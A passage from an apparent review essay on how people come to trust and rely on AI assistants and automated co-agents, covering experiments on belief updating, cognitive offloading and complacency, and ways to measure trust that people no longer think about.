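Biswas and colleagues showed that people adjusted their estimates of an AI assistant's accuracy too little. To do this, they calculated each person's S from three questions at the start of a task. They asked how likely the AI was to get the next answer right, and what the person's estimate would become if the AI got that answer right or if it got it wrong. Someone who replies 70, 73 and 64 per cent has an S of about 10.

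People changed their minds about half as much as they had said they would. Over ten rounds of each task, the changes they reported averaged 52 per cent of those their own S implied, or between 47 and 49 per cent when the researchers were less strict about leaving out inconsistent answers.

Some of this gap may come from the measurement. People may exaggerate when they imagine their reaction to a single answer, and errors in the estimates of S would also push the measured percentage down. An average of one half could also come from people who sometimes adjust fully and sometimes repeat their last answer.

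Smaller steps, like extra weight on failures, do not by themselves make the order of outcomes matter. If each step is half as large as the one an ideal counter would take after the same outcomes, the total change is also half as large. After five successes and five failures, the operator would end at 0.65 instead of 0.60, whichever came first. Smaller steps do keep people close to their starting estimate for longer, which makes the source of that estimate important.

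A person's starting estimate comes partly from their general attitude toward automation. In the same experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation was associated with a starting estimate about 8 points higher out of 100. Part of the estimate may also carry over from other tasks.

When Biswas and colleagues subtracted each person's average from the data, which takes out general optimism about AI, the carry-over from a 10-point difference shrank from 3 or 4 points to 0.4 and was no longer significant. This test is probably too strict. It has only two observations per person, and it tends to underestimate carry-over because a person's estimate at the start of the second task also influences their estimate at the end.

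A better test uses the assistant's actual accuracy, which was 30 per cent for grammar, 60 per cent for travel planning and 90 per cent for questions about images. The researchers varied the order of the tasks, so chance determined whether someone began a task after a good or a bad experience. Each 10 points of accuracy in the previous task raised the next starting estimate by about 0.9 points. Some carry-over therefore seems to be real but modest, since people who had just seen the assistant get 90 per cent right started about 5 points higher than those who had just seen it get 30 per cent right.

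Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as a departure from rational belief, because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict. If one assistant does all three jobs, its grammar mistakes are some evidence about how well its makers built it, so a sensible person could give them a little weight when judging its other work. The whole record would then include performance on other tasks.

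People also seem to respond weakly to the record when they have money at stake. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. People could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

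The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. A person who cares only about average winnings would make these bids if they put the tool's chance of success at 54, 48 and 42 per cent. The tool's actual success rates in the demonstration were 90, 70 and 50 per cent, so a 40-point difference in the record led to a 12-point difference in implied belief. In the Beta model, this corresponds to an S of about 23, more than twice the number of rounds people had seen.

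The bids reflect more than belief in the tool. People had to write their own prompts, so someone who thought the tool was excellent but doubted their own prompts would bid low. Someone who disliked gambling would also bid low. These motives could explain why the bids were low overall, but they explain less well why the bids differed so little between the groups, unless people thought success depended mainly on their own prompts.

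Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference between the average bid after failures on simple diagrams ($0.23) and after failures on complex ones ($0.25), as one would expect if people simply tallied successes and failures. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, since a tool that cannot draw three boxes in a row seems hard to predict. Participants' general opinion of how useful AI is did fall more after failures on simple diagrams, so the kind of failure had some effect.

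The experiment also varied the order of the demonstration. Some people saw the diagrams in roughly increasing complexity and others saw them in reverse, so the same failures came early for some and late for others. Comparing the two groups' bids in the published data would show whether early failures affected a decision involving real money more than late ones did.

### Bad advice first, good advice afterwards

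People's reliance can also recover while they keep receiving advice. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had 87 people manage flood protection for a city. In each of ten rounds, participants forecast the next turning point in a river's water level, saw an adviser's forecast and could then change their own. They lost tokens for every centimetre of error. The adviser was either an algorithm or a human expert, but the forecasts were the same. The first forecast was very bad, and anyone who followed it lost 30 per cent of their starting tokens. The other nine were good.

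The researchers expected the bad forecast to turn people away from the algorithm more than from the expert, but found no clear evidence of this. Over the following rounds, people increased their use of the algorithm's advice more than their use of the expert's. The average weight of advice across the experiment was 0.40 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the expert.

The machine's terrible first forecast may not count against the importance of early correctness, because people saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods along with each forecast. They had a summary of a much longer record before the first round began, which would mean a large S in the Beta model. They could easily dismiss one terrible forecast after 34 reasonable ones as an outlier. The result might have been different if people had known nothing about the adviser, as in the insect experiment.

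Leffrang and colleagues suggest that old failures are harder to remember than recent successes, which is close to a fixed step. Their experiment cannot distinguish a fixed step from counting, because everyone received the bad forecast first and nine good rounds would restore trust under either rule. If some people had received the bad forecast in round 5 instead, a fixed step would predict that they would show lower reliance in round 10 than the others, while counting would predict no difference.

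A longer record may also include things that a count of successes leaves out. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kahr and colleagues, *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, on logistics experts' long-term work with an AI planning system.

### When the machine changes

Counting every outcome equally makes sense only if the machine stays the same. Guo and Yang's model assumes that it does, and they name robots that learn and improve as a case for further research. Suppose a controller is wrong in its first five rounds and right in the next fifteen. An operator who counts every outcome equally, again starting from 0.7 with an S of 10, ends with a belief of only 0.73. An operator who uses a fixed step of 0.3 ends above 0.99.

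The main difficulty for the simplest form of the view, an equal count, is that it predicts Berger's call centre managers would have relied less on the improving software, but they relied on it more. A fixed step could explain this because it favours recent rounds. The whole-record view can therefore account for some of the evidence for visible learning, but only if people give older outcomes less weight.

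When a machine's performance is steady, giving less weight to its older results makes a short run of bad luck look like a real decline. How much less weight they should get depends on how quickly the machine is likely to change, which people also have to guess. Someone who knows that a machine is learning should quickly discount its early failures. The "learning" labels in the experiments on algorithm aversion may have worked partly because people took them to mean that the old record was out of date.

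The participant in the Frost Hollow study had more information than either rule takes into account. Over 60 trials with untrained co-agents, he could learn how such partners usually improve as well as how the current one was doing. By the later sessions, he may have been comparing each co-agent with that usual pattern, so one that was useful after two gusts would have stood out as a good partner.

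## The view that people rely to save effort and trust comes later

In the fourth view, people often rely on a machine before they trust it. They hand over a tiring task, nothing goes wrong, and trust follows. In the other three views, people judge the machine by its early successes, visible improvement or whole record before they depend on it.

### The chore in Frost Hollow

The participant in the Frost Hollow study found counting in his head tiring, and wrote that it stopped him from letting his mind wander "even for a moment". His notes for the second session begin, "Another 8 sessions of this? Sigh." With a co-agent he could daydream, because a vibration would alert him when he needed to pay attention. The researchers had made mental timing difficult partly to encourage him to use this cue.

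He thought he was "too eager" to hand over the timing, and that he stopped counting and began to follow the cues earlier than he "strategically should". If his reliance had followed his trust, he would have had no reason to think it came too soon.

He stopped counting without deciding to. Partway through a calm gap, he would realise "in a bit of a panic" that he had forgotten to start counting. Then the cue came, he moved, and nothing went wrong. Pilarski and colleagues think the panic suggests that he did not yet fully trust the co-agent, and that its competence then encouraged him to trust it more.

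Another possible explanation for the panic is that the participant stopped counting because he already trusted the co-agent, and became alarmed only when he thought about it. A passenger who trusts a driver enough to doze off may likewise wake with a start. The participant also wrote that trust in the co-agent let his mind wander, which implies that the trust came first. Pilarski and colleagues leave open whether trust leads people to offload mental work or the wish to offload it leads to "premature trust", but they think trust and reliance most likely develop together.

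### Why people hand over mental work

Psychologists call this behaviour cognitive offloading. Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), define it as using physical action to make a task less mentally demanding, such as by tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. According to a summary of their main points in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, how much people offload is influenced by how demanding the task would otherwise be and by how good they think they are at it, which they may misjudge.

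Both influences can affect people before they know anything about the machine's accuracy, and both were present in Frost Hollow. Counting was hard, and the participant suspected that he counted faster in the tense moments when he was banking a point.

*Offloading under cognitive load* (Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people would hand part of a tiring task to a computer. People watched 19 identical circles move around a screen for 11 seconds and tracked up to six that were highlighted at the start. They chose how many to follow, gaining a point for each one they identified correctly and losing a point for each mistake. After 25 rounds alone, they did 50 more with a "computer partner" that tracked whatever they left.

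The computer never made a mistake, but the first 26 people did not know that in advance. They tracked an average of 3.42 circles alone and 2.68 with the computer. The researchers told another 26 people that the computer was flawless, and this group averaged 3.35 circles alone and 2.19 with the computer. The groups did not differ significantly in how many circles they kept for themselves. Neither people's ratings of the computer's reliability and competence nor their ratings of their trust in automation generally predicted how much they handed over to the computer.

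Trust seems to have contributed little to people's reliance on the computer, but the evidence is thin. With 52 people, the study could have missed a moderate link between the two, and people gave their ratings only at the end. About a fifth of the first group also said they had checked the computer's choices for the first few rounds and stopped once they saw that it was accurate, so they relied on it because it was right early.

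Even people who knew the computer was perfect kept tracking about two circles themselves. To find out why, Wahn and Schmitz (2024), in *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, let 78 new participants spend a round on a paper puzzle about mentally rotating shapes if they left all six circles to the computer. In two of the three experiments, each correct puzzle answer earned 10 cents, but participants would lose €5 of their €15 fee if overall tracking accuracy fell below 90 per cent.

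People who had heard nothing about the computer's accuracy handed over the whole tracking task in 51 per cent of rounds, with their own money at risk. The figure was 82 per cent among people who knew the computer was flawless, and 57 per cent among those who knew this but earned nothing from the puzzles. When Wahn and Schmitz compared the two paid experiments with their earlier study, having a puzzle to do explained 28 per cent of the variation in how much people handed over, while knowing the computer's accuracy explained 8 per cent.

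The comparison supports the view that people's own situation can matter more than what they know about the machine, though the people with and without puzzles took part in different studies. The 8 per cent may also understate the importance of accuracy, since everyone could watch the computer get every circle right. In the combined data, people who rated the computer as more reliable and competent did offload more.

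The puzzles also complicate the idea that people want to save effort. Mentally rotating shapes is hard work, so those who took the puzzles swapped one demanding task for another. Many said they did so to avoid boredom. People seem to want to stop spending attention on a chore when they have a better use for it, which for the Frost Hollow participant could be as simple as daydreaming.

Offloading did not change over the 50 rounds in either paid experiment. If people had started by saving effort and then learned to trust the computer, the group that knew nothing about its accuracy might have offloaded more over time. Perhaps people needed only a few correct rounds to decide whether to trust it. Trust may also have grown without further affecting what people did.

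### Relying on aids that make mistakes

People had good reason to rely on the computer in these experiments, so the results cannot show whether they would accept a worse partner for convenience. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) surveys earlier research, which suggests that people often do. They rely on flawed automation to save mental resources for other tasks, and they rely on automation more when they are short of time. But an aid that is right less than about 70 to 75 per cent of the time may leave people worse off than no aid.

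Expecting a task to be hard may be enough to make people rely on automation. Zhang and colleagues describe a visual search experiment by Schwark and others in which people used an automated aid more when a task was labeled difficult, whether or not it was. But when the tasks labeled difficult also carried higher rewards, people relied more on themselves. They seem to have been willing to make the effort when the result mattered more.

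In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, 36 students decided whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. In two of the three sessions, a cartoon figure suggested an answer. One figure was right 82 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, no better than chance. Students answered more slowly with the less accurate figure than with no aid.

Zhang and colleagues excluded four students from the analysis who, on hard shapes, were wrong more than half the time when the better figure misled them. They took this as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task. That rule is reasonable for a study of how people process advice, but someone trying to save effort would also copy a fairly accurate aid. Experiments that exclude such people will underestimate how common effort-saving reliance is.

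### The expectation that machines are perfect

People who rely on a machine before seeing it work may do so because they already trust it. They may expect it to be perfect, an assumption that could also explain the first-failure effect. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema, an idea associated mainly with the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues.

Someone who assumes that a tracking program never fails, and hands it six circles in the first round, already trusts it, even if that trust has no basis. This is a problem for the view that trust comes later, because early reliance doesn't prove that people were trying to save effort.

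But the two explanations may be connected. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, suggest that people assume machines are perfect because they are thinking about what they could gain. They give the example of people who trusted ChatGPT's answers before learning that it made up citations. If the prospect of less work makes a machine seem more reliable, people who want to offload work would trust the machine before they rely on it. This would be the premature trust that Pilarski and colleagues had in mind.

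An expectation that machines are perfect can't explain the Frost Hollow notes, because the participant knew that each co-agent started untrained. His eagerness to stop counting is therefore better evidence for the influence of effort than the same behaviour from a newcomer would be.

### Complacency as a matter of attention

Reliance that begins as a way to save effort can continue because the person stops looking for mistakes. Researchers call this complacency. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained complacency in terms of attention, although the word suggests laziness or blind faith. It occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

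The classic experiment is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected was consistently low or consistently high for some people, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

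After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at catching the automation's failures if its detection rate stayed constant than if it kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently in both cases.

The second result matters more for the effort view. People missed the failures only when they had other work to do. If too much trust had been the only cause, they should have missed them with nothing else to do as well. Trust may still have played a part, since people with a full workload have to decide which task to neglect, and automation that always behaves the same way is an obvious choice.

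A partner that learns on the job is more like the changing automation, at least at first, because its cues keep shifting and give people a reason to watch it. People would be more likely to become complacent once its performance settled. The Frost Hollow participant never worked with one co-agent for more than five minutes, so the study couldn't show what happens after 20 minutes with a steady one.

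### A fast assistant and a slow one

An assistant that answers immediately saves more effort than one that answers late, because the person can use its answer instead of working out their own. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared one assistant of each kind. Neither assistant learned during the experiment, so "fast" here refers to how soon it responded, not to learning speed, which is how the co-agents in Frost Hollow differed.

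Seventeen people wore virtual reality headsets that showed the view from a drone over dark countryside. A marker appeared over each object on the ground, and they had 2.5 seconds to say whether the object was a target. The marker's colour showed whether one of two machine assistants had classed the object as a target. The fast assistant coloured the marker at once and was right 78 per cent of the time. The slow one took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 per cent of the time. Each person worked with each assistant for three blocks of 50 objects.

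| Assistant | People's accuracy when it was right | People's accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, 78% accurate | 87.1% | 50.2% |
| Slow, 90% accurate | 90.3% | 61.1% |

Baker and colleagues call the response to the fast assistant "blind compliance", which seems too strong. With only two possible answers, a person who blindly copied a wrong assistant would never be right, but these people were right half the time.

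A simple model gives a better idea of how often they copied. Suppose that people copy the assistant in a share c of cases, and otherwise use their own eyes, with accuracy p:

accuracy when the assistant is right = c + (1 − c) × p

accuracy when the assistant is wrong = (1 − c) × p

The difference between the two lines is c, so people copied the fast assistant about 37 per cent of the time and the slow one about 29 per cent. The model assumes that the assistant's mistakes had nothing to do with how hard the object was to recognise. The values of p are about 80 and 86 per cent, so people may also have looked less carefully when an answer was already on the screen.

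On these figures, people relied somewhat more on the faster assistant, even though it was less accurate. This fits the view that people rely to save effort and is hard to reconcile with any view in which reliance simply follows accuracy. The effect of speed is normally hard to isolate when accuracy also differs, but here the slow assistant's greater accuracy should have increased reliance on it, so the difference in accuracy probably hid part of the effect of speed.

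Other weaknesses are more serious. The slow assistant was wrong only about 15 times per person. The paper also describes the workload in two conflicting ways, as high throughout and as alternating between low and high from block to block. If it did alternate, workload could explain some of the difference.

People may also have relied less on the slow assistant just because its advice came late. Someone who has recognised the object after a second gains little from advice that arrives at that point, however much they trust the assistant. The bit cascade had the same disadvantage in Frost Hollow, where its cues often came after the participant had left. Baker and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each decision but not how much they trusted the assistant, so their results cannot show whether trust followed reliance.

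### Why effort may not be enough

The main objection to the effort view is that people stop using machines that visibly fail. They did so in the forecasting experiments on algorithm aversion, even though using the model would have been less work than forecasting themselves. In one difficult Frost Hollow trial, the participant went back to his own count after unreliable cues and several hits from the wind. Counting was as tiring as before, so the wish to avoid it cannot have decided his choice. Effort may explain when people start to rely on a machine, but its performance seems to have more influence on whether they continue.

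People also turn down help more often than one would expect if their main motive were to save effort, which would more often lead them to rely too much than too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues which found that relying too little is more common. The study's own participants missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and let it mislead them in 1.7 per cent.

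The complacency experiment weakens this objection. Its automation did fail, but people with other work to do often missed the failures. A failure can reduce reliance only if the person is paying attention or the consequence is impossible to overlook, as it was when the wind emptied the heat gauge. When mistakes are easy to miss and the person is busy, the workload that led them to rely on the machine can also keep them relying on it. Experiments in which people have a single task and get feedback after every round are likely to make reliance look more fragile than it is in a busy control room.

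### Varying the load before anyone sees a result

To find out whether trust or reliance comes first, researchers would have to vary how tiring the task is before people have any evidence of the machine's accuracy. The experiment by Wahn and Schmitz could do this with only a few changes. The researchers would randomly choose which people had a puzzle to do during the first ten rounds. They would not show anyone the computer's choices in those rounds or say anything about its accuracy. People would rate their trust in the computer after learning whether they had a puzzle, but before deciding how many circles to hand over.

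For the next 20 rounds, nobody would have a puzzle. Everyone would see the computer track the same circles, with the same few mistakes, whatever they had handed over before. They would then rate their trust again. The possible explanations lead to different results for the people who started with a puzzle, compared with those who did not:

| Explanation | Trust before any results | Reliance in the first ten rounds | Trust after 20 visible rounds |
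|---|---|---|---|
| Trust comes first, and load has no effect | Same | Same | Same |
| The wish to offload creates premature trust | Higher | Higher | Higher, unless the record corrects it |
| Reliance comes first and creates trust | Same | Higher | Higher |
| Load creates reliance without trust | Same | Higher | Same |

The third result would need explaining, because both groups would have seen the same record. One possibility is Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, in which people work out their attitudes partly from their own behaviour. Someone who has handed a job to the computer ten times may conclude that they must trust it. With 64 people in each group, the experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in trust of half a standard deviation.

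The puzzle could also affect trust in some other way, such as by putting people in a better mood. To rule this out, the researchers could add two groups without a puzzle, making one hand over all six circles in the first ten rounds and the other hand over none. If the first group trusted the computer more at the end, reliance would be the likely cause.

A final stage would test whether people keep relying on the computer to save effort once it starts making frequent mistakes. The researchers would again decide at random who had a puzzle. If people with a puzzle kept handing over circles for longer than people without one, the researchers would also need to know whether they had noticed the mistakes. Those who noticed and carried on would be accepting a worse result to save effort, while those who did not notice would be complacent in Parasuraman's sense.

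## How to study trust that people no longer think about

To test whether trust or reliance comes first, researchers need people to report how much they trust the machine, which may become difficult once the machine is routine. Pilarski and colleagues noticed that the Frost Hollow participant thought about trust at first, but no longer thought about it directly once he trusted a co-agent. They recommended that later studies ask people about trust, but noted that this shift might make doing so a challenge.

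The evidence for the remark is weak. One question guiding his notes was how much he noticed or thought about the other agent at the beginning, middle and end, which could have prompted him to report a change. He also wrote the notes after each session, when he was thinking about trust again.

Few people wonder whether their watch is right each time they look at it. If people come to trust co-agents in the same way, trust ratings may be most informative in the early rounds and least informative later, when people depend on the machine most.

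### A quiet belief or an absence of questions

On one reading, trust is a belief that people still hold but no longer think about. Someone who has worked with a co-agent for an hour believes that its cues come in time, much as they believe that their front door opens inwards. They can say so when asked, even if they have not thought about it all day.

People's reported beliefs do seem informative, since they predicted how often people delegated in the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues. The link was weakest for questions about images. The researchers attribute this to a ceiling effect, because people already delegated these questions so often that there was little room for more. But the link would also be weaker if routine reliance depended less on reported beliefs.

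C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a case that is awkward for the belief reading. On a narrow country highway, another driver lost control and hit Nguyen's car head-on. Nguyen would have given the same opinion of the average driver's goodwill before and after the accident, and relied on other drivers just as much. What had gone was the ability to drive without constant suspicion. A questionnaire about other drivers' goodwill would have shown no change, and neither would a record of reliance. (A questionnaire that asked how often Nguyen worried about other drivers might have done better.)

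Nguyen describes this kind of trust as "an attitude of not questioning" that something will do a given job. The attitude combines a disposition to accept that the thing will work with a second disposition to turn away questions about the first.

Nguyen's main example is a climber's rope. Beginners may have every reason to think the rope will hold and still be unable to stop worrying about it. In a training method by Arno Ilgner, they jump off just above their last anchor point repeatedly until they are bored, then climb a little higher and do it again. Eventually they stop thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb. A person who feels a useful vibration before gust after gust may go through something similar.

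If this is right, asking someone "Do you trust the next cue?" makes them think about a question they had stopped considering because they trusted the cues.

Some philosophers would deny that this is trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones's view that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, whether natural or artificial. A co-agent with 40 weights and one vibration is at best a borderline agent. Nguyen claims only that the unquestioning attitude is one of several forms of trust, and does not try to replace accounts like Jones's. The label matters little to an experimenter, because the climber changes whether or not we call the change trust.

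A more practical objection is that people may fail to question a machine for reasons other than trust, such as boredom, overload or indifference to the result. Nguyen answers that trust makes people resist questioning, whereas a neutral attitude does not. Nguyen may walk along a hiking path without thinking about the ground until a bumpy patch, but one uneven slab on a trusted sidewalk would not prompt such thoughts. An experimenter could therefore observe whether people start to question a machine when it behaves slightly oddly.

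On Nguyen's account, asking people about their trust may do less harm than it first seems, because a disposition can lapse for a moment and then return. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who doubts human memory in general, including her own, but still trusts her memory in that she never questions what she remembers having for breakfast. By the same reasoning, asking people between trials how good the co-agent is should disturb their trust less than asking them about the next cue in the middle of a trial.

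*Trust in the guise of belief* goes further, proposing that trust is what people would call belief if "belief" mainly meant whatever explains a person's actions. On this view, behaviour is the natural place to look for trust. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a basic trust in people, objects and one's own senses that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. This basic trust could not develop from a co-agent's first few cues, so it is probably not what the Frost Hollow participant meant.

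### Asking people

A questionnaire after the session does not disturb the joint work and can cover things behaviour would not reveal, such as whether people think the machine could handle a harder task. But it gives one answer for the whole session, so it cannot show when trust formed or when people stopped thinking about it.

People can also think well of an advisor without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people liked the AI's advice better than the human advice, but neither changed their behaviour when they had something to gain or lose. A person can agree with "The advisor consistently gave their best answer", an item in the paper's trust questionnaire, and still ignore the advice.

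What people report and what they do seem to agree in some experiments but not in others. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on trust in AI, lists a 2018 experiment by Yu and colleagues that had a positive effect on what people reported but none on what they did. The same group's 2017 and 2019 experiments had positive effects on both. Researchers also disagree on what to compare the reports with. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found three common ways of conceptualising reliance in recent work, and clear gaps in the measures.

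Ratings during the session can show how trust changes. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Kaniarasu and colleagues asked people working with a robot to rate their trust at set prompts, and also gave them buttons to press whenever their trust changed. A button interrupts people less than a prompt does. But people have to notice the change before they can report it, and someone who has stopped thinking about the robot is unlikely to press anything.

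Asking people to rate their trust in a machine may change the behaviour the ratings are supposed to explain. De Visser and colleagues write that merely reflecting on how much one trusts an agent can change how one sees it. They give this as a reason for measuring brain signals, but they did not test it. All their participants rated their trust, so there was no comparison group that wasn't asked. A simple test would be to ask half the people for a rating every few rounds and the other half only at the end, then compare how the two groups used the machine.

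### When the answers stop changing

Another problem with repeated questions is that people often give the same answer again. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the three-task experiment. In each of 30 rounds, participants had learned whether the AI was right and then estimated its accuracy from 0 to 100. Of the 7,200 estimates, 67.3 per cent were identical to the one before, and 76.4 per cent differed from it by less than five points.

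The earlier finding that people adjust their beliefs only about half as much as the Beta model implies comes largely from rounds in which they repeated their last answer, rather than from everyone adjusting slightly too little every time. Across all the reports compared, the slope relating reported changes to implied ones was 0.494, where 1 would match the model. Among the reports that changed at all, it was 0.949.

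Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn anything. Looking only at reports that changed favours large changes. Suppose a person's real belief rises from 70 to 80 in five steps of 2 points, when it should have risen by 4 points each time. If the person rounds to the nearest ten, the reports stay at 70 for two rounds, jump to 80 in the third and stay there. Over all five rounds, the reports move half as far as they should. In the one round in which they move, they move two and a half times as far as they should, even though the person's real belief rose slowly and steadily throughout.

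An unchanged report can therefore mean that the person learned nothing, that their belief changed too little to seem worth reporting, that they rounded, or that they were tired of the question. Researchers cannot tell from the data which explanation is correct, although paying people for accurate estimates might make small changes worth reporting.

People were more likely to change their reports when the result was surprising, such as a failure after a high estimate, so they were not simply ignoring the feedback. They changed 36 or 37 per cent of their reports in the first three rounds of a task, compared with roughly 29 to 33 per cent later. This drop could mean that trust was becoming more stable. However, the Beta model also predicts smaller changes as evidence builds up, and smaller changes are more likely to disappear in rounding.

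Some people reported the same estimate of the AI's accuracy in all 30 rounds. Their estimates were on average 29.5 points away from its actual accuracy at both the start and the end of a task. Everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. The feedback had been about equally surprising for both groups, so the people whose reports never changed had not been right from the beginning. Unchanging trust ratings may come from someone who has stopped learning or stopped answering carefully, rather than from someone whose trust has settled.

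### Watching what people do with the machine

Recording whether people follow the cue avoids these problems, but it worked poorly in Frost Hollow, where the participant also used the cue to check his own count. The timing of the cue also differed between partners. Researchers could get around the second difficulty by moving the cue on purpose. In trials with a fixed wind, they could shift each vibration at random by up to half a second in either direction and fit a line to the results:

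departure time = a + b × cue time

Both times start at the end of the last gust. The person leaves when the cue comes if b is close to 1, and by their own count if it is close to 0. Someone who uses the cue only as a check would probably ignore small shifts and react to large ones, so b would depend on the size of the shift. None of this shows why the person follows the cue, and someone who dislikes counting might have a b of 1 without much trust.

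People can also delegate only part of a task. Mehrotra and colleagues mention an experiment by Albayram and colleagues in which people chose how many images to allocate to an automated pothole inspector and answered questions about their trust. The number of images can rise gradually as people get used to the system, which a single choice between manual and automatic control would not show.

Pilarski and colleagues proposed adding a demanding second task to Frost Hollow, which people could choose to do while they gathered heat. Anyone absorbed in it would have to leave the timing to the co-agent. The time people spent on the task would give a continuous record of how much attention they had withdrawn from the wind, without researchers having to ask them about trust.

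The weakness is that people differ in how much they like the second task and in how well they can do two things at once. Two comparison trials would help, one with no co-agent and one with a cue that the person knows to be perfect:

attention released = (time with co-agent − time alone) ÷ (time with perfect cue − time alone)

A person might spend 10 per cent of a trial on the second task when working alone and 70 per cent with the perfect cue. If they spend 55 per cent with a learning co-agent, the index is (55 − 10) ÷ (70 − 10), or 0.75. This means that the person freed three quarters as much attention for the second task with the co-agent as with a cue they knew to be perfect.

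A second task also creates some of the reliance it is meant to measure, as the puzzles did in the circle-tracking experiments by Wahn and Schmitz. A high index could therefore mean that the second task was interesting. Researchers would need to vary how attractive the task is, or remove it for a while to see whether people go back to watching the wind.

Checking is closer to what Nguyen means by questioning. According to Drnec and colleagues, people monitor a system more often after it has repeatedly failed to raise an alarm. When fewer than about three quarters of its alarms are real, they tend to spend too long monitoring it. A fall in checking over a session could show that people are questioning the machine less, and an eye tracker can record checking without interrupting anyone. But people can look at a display without taking it in, and they sometimes check a machine they trust because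 they are curious.

In Frost Hollow, researchers could not observe participants checking the machine's cue, because the cue was a vibration and participants counted silently. To study checking, researchers would have to make it observable. They could add a button that briefly shows how many seconds have passed since the last gust. Each press would use up a little heat, so participants would press it only when they thought checking was worth the heat.

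Hesitation may be a milder form of checking. *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023) combined a trust rating after every trial with a record of how far the person's mouse strayed from the most direct path to the answer. A detour might reveal doubt that the person would not think to report, or it might mean that the problem was hard. Participants also rated their confidence in each decision, which could help to tell these explanations apart.

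### Brain signals and implicit attitudes

De Visser and colleagues looked for signs of trust in the brain's response to a machine's mistakes. They analysed electrical recordings from the scalps of 19 people who watched four algorithms identify the direction of an arrow. Two of the algorithms were right 90 per cent of the time and two were right 60 per cent of the time. As a cover story, the researchers told participants that top programmers had written one algorithm at each accuracy level and poor programmers had written the other. After every block of 160 arrows, participants rated their trust in the algorithm from 0 to 9.

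The researchers measured two signals. The first comes about a fifth of a second after the algorithm's response, and researchers think it reflects automatic error detection. The second comes about a tenth of a second later and probably reflects awareness of the error. Both differed between errors and correct responses, but only the second varied with the algorithm's accuracy. After an error, the second signal averaged 6.3 microvolts for the algorithms that were usually right and 3.6 for the others. It was also larger when people reported more trust, though the link was weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.18). The cover stories affected trust ratings only at first. Once people had seen each algorithm work, their ratings followed its accuracy.

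The second signal may measure surprise. Errors by a 90 per cent accurate algorithm are rare, and rare events attract attention whether or not people trust the algorithm. Trust and surprise would occur together in any experiment where the trusted machine is also the one that seldom fails.

Trust that people no longer think about is also hard to study with this experiment, because nobody could stop monitoring for long. To keep people paying attention, the researchers had them say every 8 to 24 arrows whether the algorithm's last choice had been correct. A person who really had stopped monitoring would probably be less aware of an error, which should make the second signal smaller. High expectations would make it larger, so a middling signal could come from a trusting person who had stopped watching or from a doubtful person who was watching closely. The experiment also gave people no chance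 to rely on the algorithms.

Drnec and colleagues want to use bodily signals differently, to detect a person's decision to use or override a machine before the person acts on it. This could work while people still make that decision each time. It is less promising for someone like the Frost Hollow participant, who sometimes found that he had stopped counting without choosing to.

Another candidate is implicit attitudes, which are associations that affect people's responses even if people don't report them. In *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why* (2013), Stephanie Merritt and colleagues measured these attitudes with an Implicit Association Test. The test compares how quickly people sort words when automation shares a response key with good things and when it shares one with bad things. The participants also reported how inclined they were to trust machines, then screened simulated X-ray images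 with an automated aid.

People's implicit attitudes and their reported inclination to trust did not correlate significantly. When it was hard to tell how well the aid was doing, people with more positive implicit attitudes trusted it more, even after accounting for their reported inclination. When the aid made obvious errors, people who scored high on both measures trusted it more. People's trust can evidently have sources they do not mention when asked.

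But the test measured people's existing, unspoken attitude to automation in general. This is different from trusting one co-agent and, over an hour, ceasing to think about that trust. It would be more relevant to test people's attitude to a particular co-agent before and after they work with it. But this test would still have to interrupt the work, and it would show whether people associate the co-agent with good things, which they might do even if they checked every cue.

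### An error that nobody announces

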